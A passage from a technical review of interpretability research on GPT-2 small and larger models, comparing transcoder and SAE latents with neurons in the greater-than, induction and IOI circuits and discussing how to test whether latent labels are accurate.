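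The parity latent, 399423, has even less to do with comparing years. It was the sixth most influential of 146 latents for the answer "20". Goodfire takes it to represent opposition in general, because it activates most strongly just before the second word of contrasting pairs. The evidence is only a heatmap and a list of texts, and Goodfire did not test the idea by changing the latent's activation. Another latent promotes multiples of five and suppresses the numbers next to them, which may reflect people's habit of writing round numbers.

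These latents appear partly because of how Goodfire selected them. Attribution to the score of "20" includes everything that contributes to that score, such as 20 being even and round. Tracing from the difference between the scores of later and earlier years would have excluded latents that affect both groups equally. Goodfire acknowledges that combining several prompts might also have removed distracting latents and left a cleaner circuit.

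### When a latent's texts disagree with its effects

For several latents, the strongest text examples appear inconsistent with the heatmap. The examples for latent 425104 suggest a comparison, because it is active before the larger years in a series, and one example involves a date in Roman numerals. But its heatmap barely depends on the start year, so the latent raises 62 even when the war began in 1790. Latent 349410 is active only for 1711 on the war prompts, but its text examples cover many different numbers.

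Goodfire does not identify a definite cause. They suggest that a heatmap treats each latent in isolation, while the text examples come from the full model, where latents interact. They also note that researchers developed this kind of heatmap for neurons, which write one vector each, and that it may not work for CLT latents, which write several.

There may be no contradiction for latent 425104. Every test prompt has the form "from the year 17YY to 17", so the next number should always be larger than YY. A latent that detects this situation would be active for all start years, and its fixed profile would favour late years in general. On this reading, 425104 detects that a larger number is due, and the comparison with the start year happens elsewhere.

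Indirect effects could also matter. Latent 425104 is in layer 8, and in the original circuit MLP 8 works mostly by influencing MLPs 9 to 11. The heatmap includes what the latent writes directly into later layers' outputs, but leaves out the effects of any later latents it activates.

The war prompts may be too uniform to show how latent 349410 behaves in general, since they vary only the start year, whereas ordinary text varies everything else as well. "Active on 11" and "active before small numbers" could both be true in different contexts, so neither would be a safe general label for the latent.

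Goodfire concludes that CLTs find relevant, interpretable latents without the laborious experiments of the original study, but give a less clean picture than neurons do. Goodfire selected the example latents by hand and did not ablate them, so the results don't establish how much of GPT-2 small's greater-than behaviour these latents explain.

### Whether neurons would have been enough

The CLT account is untidy, which raises the question of whether learned latents were necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier research dismissed neurons too quickly. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model much larger than GPT-2 small, on subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes".

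They identify two reasons why neurons had looked worse than SAE latents. One is that earlier comparisons wrongly used the coordinates of an MLP's output vector as the alternative to latents. No nonlinearity acts on these coordinates one at a time, so there is no particular reason for anything in the model to align with them. Using the neurons' own activations gave circuits about 100 times smaller than using the output coordinates.

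The other reason is the method for ranking neurons. Earlier work used integrated gradients, which averages a neuron's estimated effect over several steps between two prompts. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a constant on the prompt under study. For instance, Llama's activation function is x × σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1, and RelP holds σ(x) fixed. The two approaches can differ greatly. At x = −1.28, the output is −0.28. RelP credits whatever produced that input, but a simple gradient doesn't because the curve is flat there.

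To score a circuit, they replaced every neuron outside it with its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of full model − score with everything ablated),

where the score is the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms. They also ablated the circuit itself to check that the score then collapsed. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and were about as economical as SAE latents. Further experiments on two of Google's Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

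In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 important neurons. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". As expected, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. But they concede that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

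The first of their corrections doesn't affect the greater-than test, because Dunefsky and colleagues compared latents with real neuron activations. The second does, because ranking by variance is a weak way to find important neurons. A better ranking might have narrowed or closed the gap below k = 24.

### Latents that match single neurons

It is also possible that many transcoder latents are close copies of neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They counted a latent as matching a neuron if its reading and writing directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with that neuron's.

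The matching latents were rare in early layers. In later layers, they made up a minority of each dictionary but often more than half of all latent activations. In Google's Gemma 3 family, their share of late-layer activations rose from 58% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They checked which latents from one run had a close counterpart in the other.

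| Latents in dictionary | Found in both runs | Match a neuron | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smallest dictionary, 94% of the latents that matched a neuron reappeared, compared with about 9% of the others. In the largest, the figures were 91% and about 1%. Making the dictionary 30 times wider only about doubled the number of latents that both runs found. The total of 22,000 is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron units, counting positive and negative activations separately. However, many latents in a wide dictionary hardly ever activate, so the low percentages for latents that didn't match a neuron partly reflect unused capacity.

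The matching latents also account for most of the agreement between the transcoder and the layer it replaces. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how their outputs respond to small changes in the input, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The full transcoder and the matching latents alone both scored about 0.3, while the remaining latents scored about 0.05. This supports the concern that a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output while computing it differently.

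The paper's closest case to greater-than is addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which other researchers had traced to 28 neurons in one MLP. Most of the transcoder latents that wrote to the relevant part of the residual stream matched these neurons. Ablating those latents' contributions reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Learned latents still had some advantages over neurons. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the latent and the neuron that best detected it, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. That text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the latents but almost none of the neurons. Latents also tended to be more selective. A latent that matched a neuron was typically active about a third as often, and the neurons looked about as monosemantic as latents only at their strongest activations. To predict a translation of the Russian word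 for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons, while the transcoder combined neurons into latents that responded specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such combinations.

They also looked briefly at two cross-layer transcoders and found that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. This evidence is preliminary and comes from other models, but it is a reason to be careful with Goodfire's account, in which latents can skip the intermediate MLPs that the original circuit includes.

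### Why GPT-2 small may be different

All the models in these two studies have gated MLPs, in which each neuron takes two readings from the stream and multiplies them:

gated neuron: activation = f(w₁ · x) × (w₂ · x)

GPT-2 small's neuron: activation = f(w · x + b)

Here f is the curve that squashes most negative values towards zero. A gated neuron is strongly active only when both readings are large, so it can respond to a narrower range of inputs. Its strong activations also stand out more, because its activation grows roughly fourfold when both readings rise from 2 to 4. A neuron in GPT-2 small has only one reading, and doubling it only doubles the activation. Arora and colleagues suggest that the switch to gated MLPs may have helped models pack in more features while keeping activations sparse. If they are right, GPT-2 small's neurons may be less suitable as units than Llama's.

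GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in a layer, and Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoder has 24,576 latents, so latents that each copied a different neuron could make up at most 12.5% of the dictionary.

However, a transcoder latent can copy a neuron in GPT-2 small more closely than it can copy a gated neuron. The latent takes one dot product with its input, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which is almost exactly what a GPT-2 small neuron does. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not include the existing GPT-2 small transcoders in the matching test, though the test would be simple to run on them because it needs only the weights.

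*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on GPT-2 small itself. An MLP ends with a matrix W that converts its neurons' activations into a vector for the residual stream. The paper approximates W as a product AB of two mostly zero matrices and uses the 768 numbers between A and B as the units. Each unit reads from some of the neurons and writes to some of the stream's coordinates, so it is a weighted group of neurons. Fitting the matrices took about 16,000 tokens, while the transcoders used for comparison took about 2 million.

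The greater-than experiment replaced the output matrix of MLP 8 and counted how many nonzero connections a circuit needed to keep the full score. When all units outside the circuit were set to zero, the replacement's sparser setting needed 12,303 connections, while a transcoder with 3,072 latents needed 184,320. These counts exaggerate the gap because each transcoder latent has 3,840 connections, so the transcoder's circuit contained only 48 latents. An average unit in the sparser setting has 768 connections, which suggests a circuit of about 16 units. The sparser setting also approximated the original model less accurately than the transcoder did. And since MLPs 9 to 11 were intact, the model could still do much of the comparison between years regardless of changes to MLP 8.

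Yan and colleagues got mixed results across four tasks when they replaced the whole of MLP 8, as transcoders normally do. With their units, ablating fewer connections often produced the same drop in performance, but a standard transcoder with 24,576 latents was competitive on several measures of how few units could preserve the behaviour. They also warn that different data, starting points or sparsity settings could give different units.

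Of the six highest-ranked units examined in layers 6, 8 and 10, four appeared to track numbers, quantities or measurements. One in layer 10, for instance, was most active on years such as 1758 and 1795. This fits the task, but a language model wrote the labels from just 2,048 tokens of text, and many of the quoted passages describe lobsters, including their lengths, depths and dates of discovery. Units that respond to numbers would be easy to find in such a sample, which is also too small to show what else the units respond to.

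None of these experiments tests GPT-2 small's individual neurons. The nearest comparison is a separate model of the same size, also without gates, that Yan and colleagues trained from the start to have mostly zero weights. On greater-than, circuits made of that model's neurons needed about as many connections as circuits made of the units from GPT-2 small. Ungated neurons can therefore form circuits with few connections when training forces the weights to be sparse, but GPT-2 small had no such training. Researchers could test whether its neurons do as well as latents by ranking the neurons of MLP 10 by attribution, as Arora and colleagues did in Llama, ranking the transcoder's latents in the same way, and comparing the two on prompts not used for the ranking.

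## Case study: attention features in the induction and IOI circuits

The induction and indirect object identification (IOI) circuits consist mostly of attention heads. Each attention layer has only 12 heads, while each MLP has 3,072 neurons, so describing a circuit by its heads is much coarser than describing it by its neurons. Latents can therefore add more here than in the greater-than circuit, where it was unclear how much better they were than neurons.

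### What each head writes

Kissane and colleagues surveyed all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. For each head, they took the ten latents with the highest weight-based attribution to that head and looked at the texts that activated them. If all ten were closely related, the head was a candidate for having a single role.

| Top ten latents | Heads | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
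| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More varied | 118 | 81.9% |

The survey found several known roles. All ten latents for head 4.11 suggested that it copies information from the previous token, which is its role in the IOI circuit. Eight of the ten for head 3.0 responded to repeated tokens. The survey also found roles new to the researchers, such as head 8.1 copying prepositions like "with" and "from". Early layers mostly had latents for single tokens and pairs of tokens, middle layers had more abstract ones, and the last layer again had mainly grammatical ones.

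Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. This figure counts the eight heads with minor exceptions as having several roles, and it falls to 85% if they are counted as having one. It also depends on how broadly one defines a role. All ten latents for head 5.10 track what a text is about and raise the scores of related words. The person labelling them counted the head as polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated, but one could equally say that it has a single role, tracking context.

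The researchers treat their figure as a lower bound, because ten latents can easily miss a head's less prominent roles. In the IOI circuit, for example, head 7.9 is an S-inhibition head, which steers attention away from the repeated name, but its top latents respond to reasoning phrases such as "for which" and "just because". Head 10.6 is a backup name mover, but its top latents concern official titles. The ranking also favours latents that one head writes almost alone, so it would tend to miss a role that several heads share.

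To check that the latents reflected real behaviour, Kissane and colleagues tested head 10.2 without using the dictionary. Its top latents suggested two unrelated roles, copying digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and completing "pic.twitter.com/" addresses with random-looking characters. The researchers built a set of prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. In both sets, ablating 10.2 had the largest effect on the loss. This is good evidence that head 10.2 has both roles, but the test covers only one of the 130 heads that the survey counted as having several roles, and compares it only with the other 11 heads in its layer.

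### Long and short prefixes

An induction head continues a repeated pattern by raising the score of B after "A B … A". This behaviour is spread across many latents, with different latents for different next tokens. In a small two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found 586 latents that came mostly from the main induction head, about 5% of all the latents that were ever active. For each one, they took the token B whose score it raised most and checked whether the latent stayed inactive when "A B" first appeared, then became active when A returned. Of the 586 latents, 450 passed this test, compared with 3 of 500 latents that came little from the induction head.

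GPT-2 small has several induction heads, and it was unclear why it needed more than one. Two of them, 5.1 and 5.5, are in the same layer. Kissane and colleagues looked at the top ten latents for each and noticed that those for 5.1 were active when at least two tokens in a row had appeared before. For example, if a text mentions "the old mill" and later reaches "the old", two tokens match, so this is a case for 5.1. If the later text has "an old" instead, only "old" matches. The researchers call the matching stretch the prefix, and they suspected that 5.1 needs a long one while 5.5 does not.

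They tested this without the dictionary, first on sequences of random tokens with repeats of different lengths. They measured each head's induction score, which is its average attention to the token that induction predicts. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 with one matching token and above 0.7 with longer prefixes. Head 5.5 scored about 0.7 with just one matching token.

They then took real examples of long prefixes from the model's training text and replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens with a random one, leaving a prefix of one token. Head 5.1's average induction score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, so it almost stopped doing induction, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43. In a random sample of ordinary text, most cases where head 5.1 attended strongly to a token also involved long prefixes, whereas most of those for head 5.5 involved single-token prefixes.

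The two heads are therefore not duplicates. It makes sense for them to have different roles, because a match on one common word is weak evidence that the next word will repeat too, and a match on two is stronger. Researchers could have run all of these tests before the dictionary existed, but they got the idea of varying the prefix length from the latents.

The result also fits the IOI circuit. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the first "John" follows "and" and the second follows a comma, so the repeated sequence is only one token long. Head 5.5 should respond to this repetition, but 5.1 should not. The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022 includes 5.5 but not 5.1.

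### An induction circuit and a bracket circuit

Ge and colleagues traced one case of induction through latents, using their own attention SAEs and transcoders for GPT-2 small. The text was "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." The model splits "WebM" into "Web" and "M". At the second "Web", a latent in the layer 5 attention output raises the scores of single capital letters, including the "M" that comes next.

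Most of this latent's activation comes from the first "M". A latent in MLP 0 that responds to "M" supplies 35.0%. Seven others, which mark the token as "M" or as a single capital letter, supply another 33.0%. Head 5.1 carries most of these contributions.

To find out why the head attends to that position, Ge and colleagues split its attention score into contributions from pairs of latents. The highest-scoring pairs match a latent for "Web" at the second "Web" with a latent at "M" that marks the previous token as "Web". The latent at "M" gets its information mainly through head 2.2, one of the previous-token heads in the IOI circuit. Head 2.2 attends to the previous token because of layer 0 latents that collect information about position. Researchers already expected these steps in an induction circuit, and the latents make it possible to identify the information used in each one.

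In this text, "in" comes before "Web" both times, so the prefix is long and 5.1 should be active. But the "Web" pairs would match just as well if only "Web" were repeated, so they do not explain why 5.1 needs a second matching token. Weaker pairs involving "in" might explain it, and comparing this text with a version where the first "in" is changed would test that.

The bracket circuit is simpler. Ge and colleagues found a latent in the layer 1 attention output that is active inside square brackets, and more active inside nested ones. They traced its inputs on texts of the form

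0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4.

At the tokens marked 1, 2 and 3, a layer 0 latent for opening brackets contributes 104.1%, 102.6% and 314.2% of the in-bracket latent's activation. The shares can exceed 100% because other contributions are negative. At the token marked 3, the opening-bracket latent adds about 3.1 for every unit of activation, and the other contributions subtract a net 2.1 or so. Most of the suppression comes from a layer 0 latent for closing brackets.

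Head 1.1 accounts for most of both effects. It attends to brackets whatever the current token is, mainly because of a constant term in its calculation. The attention pattern alone would show that the head attends to brackets, but not that opening brackets raise the latent and closing brackets lower it. Adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket gives the nesting depth, which is 1, 2, 1 and 0 at the tokens marked 1 to 4.

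The model only approximates this count, because an attention head averages over positions rather than summing them, and nearer brackets contribute more. The head's attention to an opening bracket also fades as the text continues, so the latent might weaken before a long bracketed passage closes. The tracing explains how the latent becomes active but doesn't cover what later layers do with it.

### The missing signal in IOI

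The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit pass on two signals, and the stronger one marks where the repeated name first appeared. Wang and colleagues traced this position signal to the duplicate-token and induction heads. When they patched in those heads' outputs from sentences with altered position signals, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. They did not investigate how an induction head produces a position signal, which latents helped to explain.

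It was unclear what "position" meant. The signal could be the token's index in the text, the distance between the two occurrences of "John", whether "John" is the first or second name, or where "John" stands relative to some other word. Swapping "Mary and John" to "John and Mary" changes all of these at once, so it cannot distinguish between them.

Before looking for the signal in their SAEs, Kissane and colleagues checked whether the reconstructions preserved it. On IOI prompts, they replaced the attention output of one layer at a time with its SAE reconstruction. This hardly changed the average logit difference in layers 1 to 6, but lowered it noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. In layers 9 to 11, the logit difference went up, but the model's probabilities also moved far from their original values, so the researchers think the SAEs were damaging the computation. They suspect that these SAEs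 lack latents for the negative name movers, which normally lower the score of the right name.

This meant they could study the induction heads, in layers 5 and 6, but not follow the whole circuit through latents. One possible reason is that the later layers need latents for particular names. Many would be needed, and each would be rare in the training text, which makes them hard for an SAE to learn.

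They started with layer 5. At the second "John", hundreds of the SAE's latents were active on at least one prompt. They set each to zero in turn, leaving the others and the reconstruction error in place, and measured the logit difference. Zeroing lowered it by more than 0.2 on average for only three latents. Removing the reconstruction error had little effect in comparison, so the error contained little that mattered here.

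All three features respond to repeated tokens whose first occurrence was near the word "and". The order of the names determines which of them matters.

| | Repeated name first | Repeated name second |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to" | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" |
| Most important latents | 7515 and 27535 | 44256 |
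| What they seem to mark | This token appeared earlier, before "and" | This token appeared earlier, after "and" |

This suggested that the position signal is simply whether the repeated name came before or after "and". The same three latents stood out when Kissane and colleagues patched only the latents' contribution to the values of the S-inhibition heads, the route the original circuit predicts. Through ablations in layers 3 and 6, they also found latents for repeated tokens that had stood next to "and", although they were not looking for them.

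How induction heads work makes the idea plausible. From the second "John", an induction head attends to the token after the first "John". If the repeated name came first in the pair, that token is "and", which the head can pick up directly. If it came second, the token is "went", and an earlier step has to record there that a pair of names has just ended. Ge and colleagues found latents that do this by collecting information from earlier tokens, mainly from "and". Weight-based attribution assigns all three layer 5 latents mainly to head 5.5. Because this head appears to do induction in both cases, the two look alike at the level of heads.

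### Testing the idea without the dictionary

The ablations show that the three directions matter, but not that their description is right. The researchers had looked only briefly at the texts that activate each latent. The SAE might also have learned "before 'and'" because the pattern is common in web text, while the model relied on something that usually accompanies it, such as being the first name mentioned. Testing the description requires changing the text and checking whether the model's behavior changes as predicted.

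Kissane and colleagues ran two patching experiments that use only the model's own activations. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second occurrence of the repeated name with the outputs from an altered prompt. They then measured how much of the average logit difference remained, where 0% is the result with those outputs set to zero and 100% is the result with the original outputs.

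The first experiment kept the order of the repeated name and "and" but changed nearly everything else. The researchers replaced the names with random ones and added filler, such as "It was a nice day", at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. The model still kept 93% of the logit difference, which it should not have done if the signal were a token's position or the distance between the names.

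That leaves another possibility, because the repeated name was also still the first or second name in the sentence. The second experiment addressed this by changing only one word, "and", to "alongside", which kept the names, their order and their distance the same. The model kept only 43%, although this is a much smaller change to the prompt. Other replacements gave similar results.

| Change to the prompt | Logit difference kept |
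|---|---|
| New names and extra filler | 93% |
| "and" becomes "plus" | 68% |
| "and" becomes "with" | 47% |
| "and" becomes "alongside" | 43% |
| "and" becomes a comma | 35% |
| "and" becomes "besides" | 33% |
| "and" becomes "including" | 29% |

The results are strong evidence that "and" is a major part of the signal, but they don't quite support the strict hypothesis that the signal depends only on which side of "and" the name appeared on. If it did, removing "and" should have removed the signal entirely. Some of the remaining signal may be other information in those outputs, such as the fact that the token is a repeat. The model may also process some of the replacements partly like "and", which would explain why "plus", which can join two names in the same way, did best.

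The two experiments don't use an SAE, so SAE reconstruction error cannot have produced the result, and someone who distrusts dictionaries can still repeat it. The experiments confirm that the model uses the relation to "and", but they don't show that latents 7515, 27535 and 44256 are the units in which it stores the relation, because another dictionary might divide the signal differently and lead to the same prediction. Ge and colleagues, who trained their own dictionaries, also found latents related to "and" in this circuit, but they traced attributions and did not test what happens when "and" changes.

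### How the signal steers attention

Kissane and colleagues also used latents to trace the signal from the layer 5 attention output, through S-inhibition head 8.6, to the query of name mover 9.9. They used Bloom's residual-stream latents for the keys, then split the attention score from the last token to the second name into contributions from pairs of latents, one on the query side and one on the key side.

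Eight pairs accounted for 62% of the variance in these scores over 100 prompts. Each pair combined one of four layer 5 latents, which included the three found by ablation, with one of two residual-stream latents that respond to names following "and". The pairs that included a reconstruction error accounted for about 15%.

The sign of the effect depends on the order of the names. When the repeated name, "John", comes before "and" ("John and Mary"), the pairs raise attention to the second name, "Mary", which is the right answer. When it comes after "and" ("Mary and John"), the pairs lower attention to the second name, which is now "John". The term "S-inhibition head" describes only the latter effect on this route, since in the first case the head works partly by promoting the right answer.

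Ge and colleagues found a similar difference by tracing one prompt of each kind. Seven of the ten heads they name belong to the original circuit. The same heads appeared in both prompts, but the latents were quite different.

When "Mary" comes second, a latent marks it as a name that follows "and". At the second "John", an induction latent picks up "and" from the token after the first "John". This latent also slightly raises the score of "and" as the next word, which is wrong here but would be right if "John and" were repeating. The final "to" then receives the information about "and", and the name movers attend to the name after "and".

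When "Mary" comes first, GPT-2 small cannot mark her as the name before "and", because it reads from left to right and has not yet seen the "and". It uses a different latent at "Mary", which GPT-4 described as marking people or objects likely to be the main topic. At the end of the prompt, the name movers attend to this main topic instead. Ge and colleagues point out that this can fail if an earlier person or object activates the same latent, although that person might also be a reasonable answer.

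The two studies describe compatible mechanisms. In prompts where "Mary" comes first, one mechanism pushes attention away from the name after "and", and the other draws it towards an important name mentioned earlier. Neither study covers the whole circuit. Kissane and colleagues examined only one route between heads, and Ge and colleagues traced only two prompts, too few to show how often the model relies on the main-topic latent. The original description, which averages over both name orders, still identifies the right heads, but it treats what seem to be at least two algorithms as one.

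### Looking for the latents behind failures

Latents can also be used to study the model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues had predicted from the circuit that repeating the right name as well as the wrong one would cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An audit from May 2026 instead started from the failures and searched for latents that behave differently on them, without a prior idea of what goes wrong.

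The audit covers 300 IOI prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 79.7% right. For each prompt, the researchers averaged the activation of each of Bloom's 24,576 residual-stream latents in layer 8 over the last three tokens. After correction for multiple comparisons, 146 latents differed significantly between failures and successes. The largest difference was for latent 17,491, whose average activation was 2.93 standard deviations higher on failures. An automatically generated label describes it as responding to "cryptographic keys".

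The latent was active when the object that one person gave the other was "the keys", although the prompts had nothing to do with cryptography. The model failed on 93.3% of these 45 prompts, compared with 7.5% of the prompts with the other seven objects. Prompts with "the keys" accounted for 42 of the 61 failures in the whole set. A program generated the prompts from templates, so the word itself is probably responsible, rather than some other difference between the prompts. In four more generated sets, the failure rate with "the keys" was always at least 75%.

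The researchers tested whether latent 17,491 disrupts the IOI circuit after the model reads "keys" in the wrong sense. They subtracted the latent's contribution from the residual stream at every token, which should have raised accuracy if the latent were causing the failures. Accuracy instead fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two on 45 prompts. Accuracy on the other prompts did not change.

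This rules out the simplest explanation, that removing this one latent at layer 8 would be enough to prevent the failures. It leaves several others:

- The damage may already have happened by layer 8, with the latent only recording that the text mentioned keys.
- Several latents may cause the failures together, so that removing one makes no difference.
- The relevant computation may be in an earlier layer.

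The result also doesn't show that the latent has no effect on anything, since the audit measured only whether the final answer was right.

A second control compared the latents with the raw residual stream. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict failure and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a random failure gets a higher prediction than a random success (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

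| What the classifier could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Latent 17,491 | 0.839 |
| The 100 latents that differed most | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 latents | 0.933 |
| The 768 numbers of the residual stream | 0.929 |

The latents therefore predict failure no better than the activations from which the SAE computes them. Their labels make them easier to interpret but add no predictive information. The baseline does not show whether the latents cause the failures, because a classifier can use information that the model ignores.

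Most of latent 17,491's score may be achievable without a neural network. A rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "the keys" would catch 69% of the failures and wrongly flag about 1% of the successes, giving it a score of 0.84, the same as the latent's. When the researchers left out prompts containing "the keys", only 5 latents still differed significantly, and the largest difference fell to about 1.4 standard deviations.

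The latent that appeared to explain the behaviour also changed with the sample, although the behaviour itself was robust. In the four additional sets of prompts, latent 17,491 never ranked first, latent 7,536 did so twice, and two others did so once each. The three "and" latents had better initial support, because Kissane and colleagues selected them by the effect of removing them, whereas the audit selected latents by how much their activity differed.

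The model may be failing on the "keys" prompts because it predicts "the", not because it confuses the two names. The audit takes the most likely next token as the model's answer, and "John gave the keys to" can naturally continue with "the", as in "the keys to the car". That answer would count as a failure even if the model still scored "Mary" above "John". On the prompts that Wang and colleagues used, the model almost always scored the right name above the other, although it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. Measuring the logit difference between the names on the "keys" prompts would show whether the model confuses them. If "Mary" still scored higher, the IOI circuit would be working as usual, and the failures would come from whatever raises the score of "the".

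## Judging whether a latent is interpretable

Latent 17,491 has the automatic label "cryptographic keys", but it was also active on an IOI prompt in which one person gave another some ordinary keys. Either the label is too narrow or the latent responds to several things. Researchers check labels by comparing them with the text that activates the latent. The easiest comparisons use only the text that activates it most strongly. Stricter comparisons also include weak activations, text that fits the label but did not activate the latent, and the latent's effect on the model's output.

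### Reading the top examples

Researchers usually start inspecting a latent with a dashboard, a page that collects information about it. Kissane and colleagues' dashboards show the 20 passages with the highest activations, some passages with weaker activations, the output tokens whose scores the latent changes most, and the heads and earlier tokens that contribute to its activation. Researchers can often suggest a label as soon as they read the top passages.

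That label can be wrong even if the pattern is clear. BERT is an older Google language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in its last layer. In a collection of text from the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In a collection from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In a collection from novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who saw only one of these collections would have had grounds to label the neuron confidently.

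To see how common this was, they gave annotators sets of ten sentences without saying whether these were top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences, so they were not just imagining patterns. However, they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, even though there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent anything in particular. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

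Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its embedding space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction share something different in each dataset. They recommend testing labels on several datasets.

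Unlike these neurons, an SAE latent is inactive on most text, which may reduce the problem. But Kissane and colleagues trained their GPT-2 small dictionaries on web pages, and labels based on similar pages may not hold for templated prompts like those in the IOI task.

### Sampling the whole activation range

Top examples also leave out most of the text on which a latent is active. When the Arabic latent described earlier was strongly active, the text was almost always Arabic, but when it was barely active, the text was usually something else. Dashboards therefore include random examples from lower activation ranges.

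How much the weak activations matter depends on how one counts them. Take an invented latent that is active on 1,000 tokens:

| Activation | Tokens | Tokens with the property |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 225 |
| 5 | 100 | 98 |

The latent's specificity is 32% (323 out of 1,000) if every token counts equally, and 87%, or (22.5 + 490) / (90 + 500), if each token is weighted by its activation. The first figure is the right one for someone who wants to use the latent as a detector. The second better reflects the latent's influence on the model, if that influence is proportional to its activation.

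### Specificity and sensitivity of the "board" latent

Kissane and colleagues tested one label in detail, on a latent from a two-layer model rather than GPT-2 small. The latent seemed to predict "board" by induction. When a text mentions a blackboard and later repeats "black", the latent is active on the second "black".

They wrote a simple rule, or proxy, that checks whether the current token appeared earlier with "board" straight after it. They then compared the rule's verdicts with the latent's activations. When the latent was strongly active, the rule nearly always agreed, and most of the total activation came from "board" induction. At low activations there were many false positives, for which Kissane and colleagues suggest three causes:

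- The rule is too simple. Some of the tokens with medium activations turned out to be looser cases of the same pattern.
- The dictionary is too small. It has about 16,000 latents, while the vocabulary alone has about 50,000 tokens, so several latents may combine to stand in for a missing one.
- Superposition causes interference between the model's features.

Only the first cause is a fault in the test. The other two mean that the latent does respond weakly to other things.

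A search of a million tokens to test sensitivity found 68 false negatives, where the rule matched but the latent was inactive. The count alone doesn't determine the sensitivity, which would be 90% if the pattern occurred 680 times but only 50% if it occurred 136 times.

They read all 68 cases and judged that "board" was clearly not the next word in any of them, often because another token was a better candidate for induction. In one piece of program code, for example, "Board" followed "on" once, but other words followed "on" in later lines. The misses therefore support changing the label slightly, from "this token came before 'board' earlier" to "'board' comes next by induction". The revision is reasonable, but it makes the label harder to refute, because almost any miss can be explained away by saying that the model did not predict "board".

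Two further tests could have refuted this label. If the latent responded to induction in general, it would have been active throughout a repeated sequence of random tokens, but it was active only where "board" came next. If it responded whenever the model expected "board", it would have been active after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk". It was inactive there, although the model confidently predicted "board", and became active when the researchers mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence. These tests are more convincing than a search for matching examples because each changes one thing for which the rival labels imply different activity.

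### How many latents people can interpret

Writing a rule for every latent would take too long, so researchers inspect a random sample to estimate how many are interpretable. In Kissane and colleagues' study, two team members together inspected 30 latents from each layer's attention-output SAE in GPT-2 small. They excluded dead latents and looked for a clear pattern in all 20 top-activating passages and throughout the weaker examples.

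| Layers | Interpretable | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 | 97% | 83% to 99.9% |
| 1 | 87% | 69% to 96% |
| 5, 10 | 80% | 61% to 92% |
| 3, 6, 9 | 77% | 58% to 90% |
| 7 | 70% | 51% to 85% |
| 11 | 63% | 44% to 80% |
| 8 | 60% | 41% to 77% |

The average is 80%. With 360 latents in total, the sampling error on the average is only about four percentage points, but the per-layer samples are too small to rank most of the layers. Layer 8 seems to be worse than layers 0, 2 and 4, since its interval does not overlap theirs. The SAEs also reconstructed layer 8 least well.

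The intervals account only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the raters. Kissane and colleagues expect some polysemantic latents to pass and some abstract ones to fail because their pattern is hard to spot. The raters also knew they were judging their own dictionaries.

Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this last problem when they compared transcoders with SAEs. They mixed 50 random latents from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE, both trained on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and rated each one without knowing where it came from.

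| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
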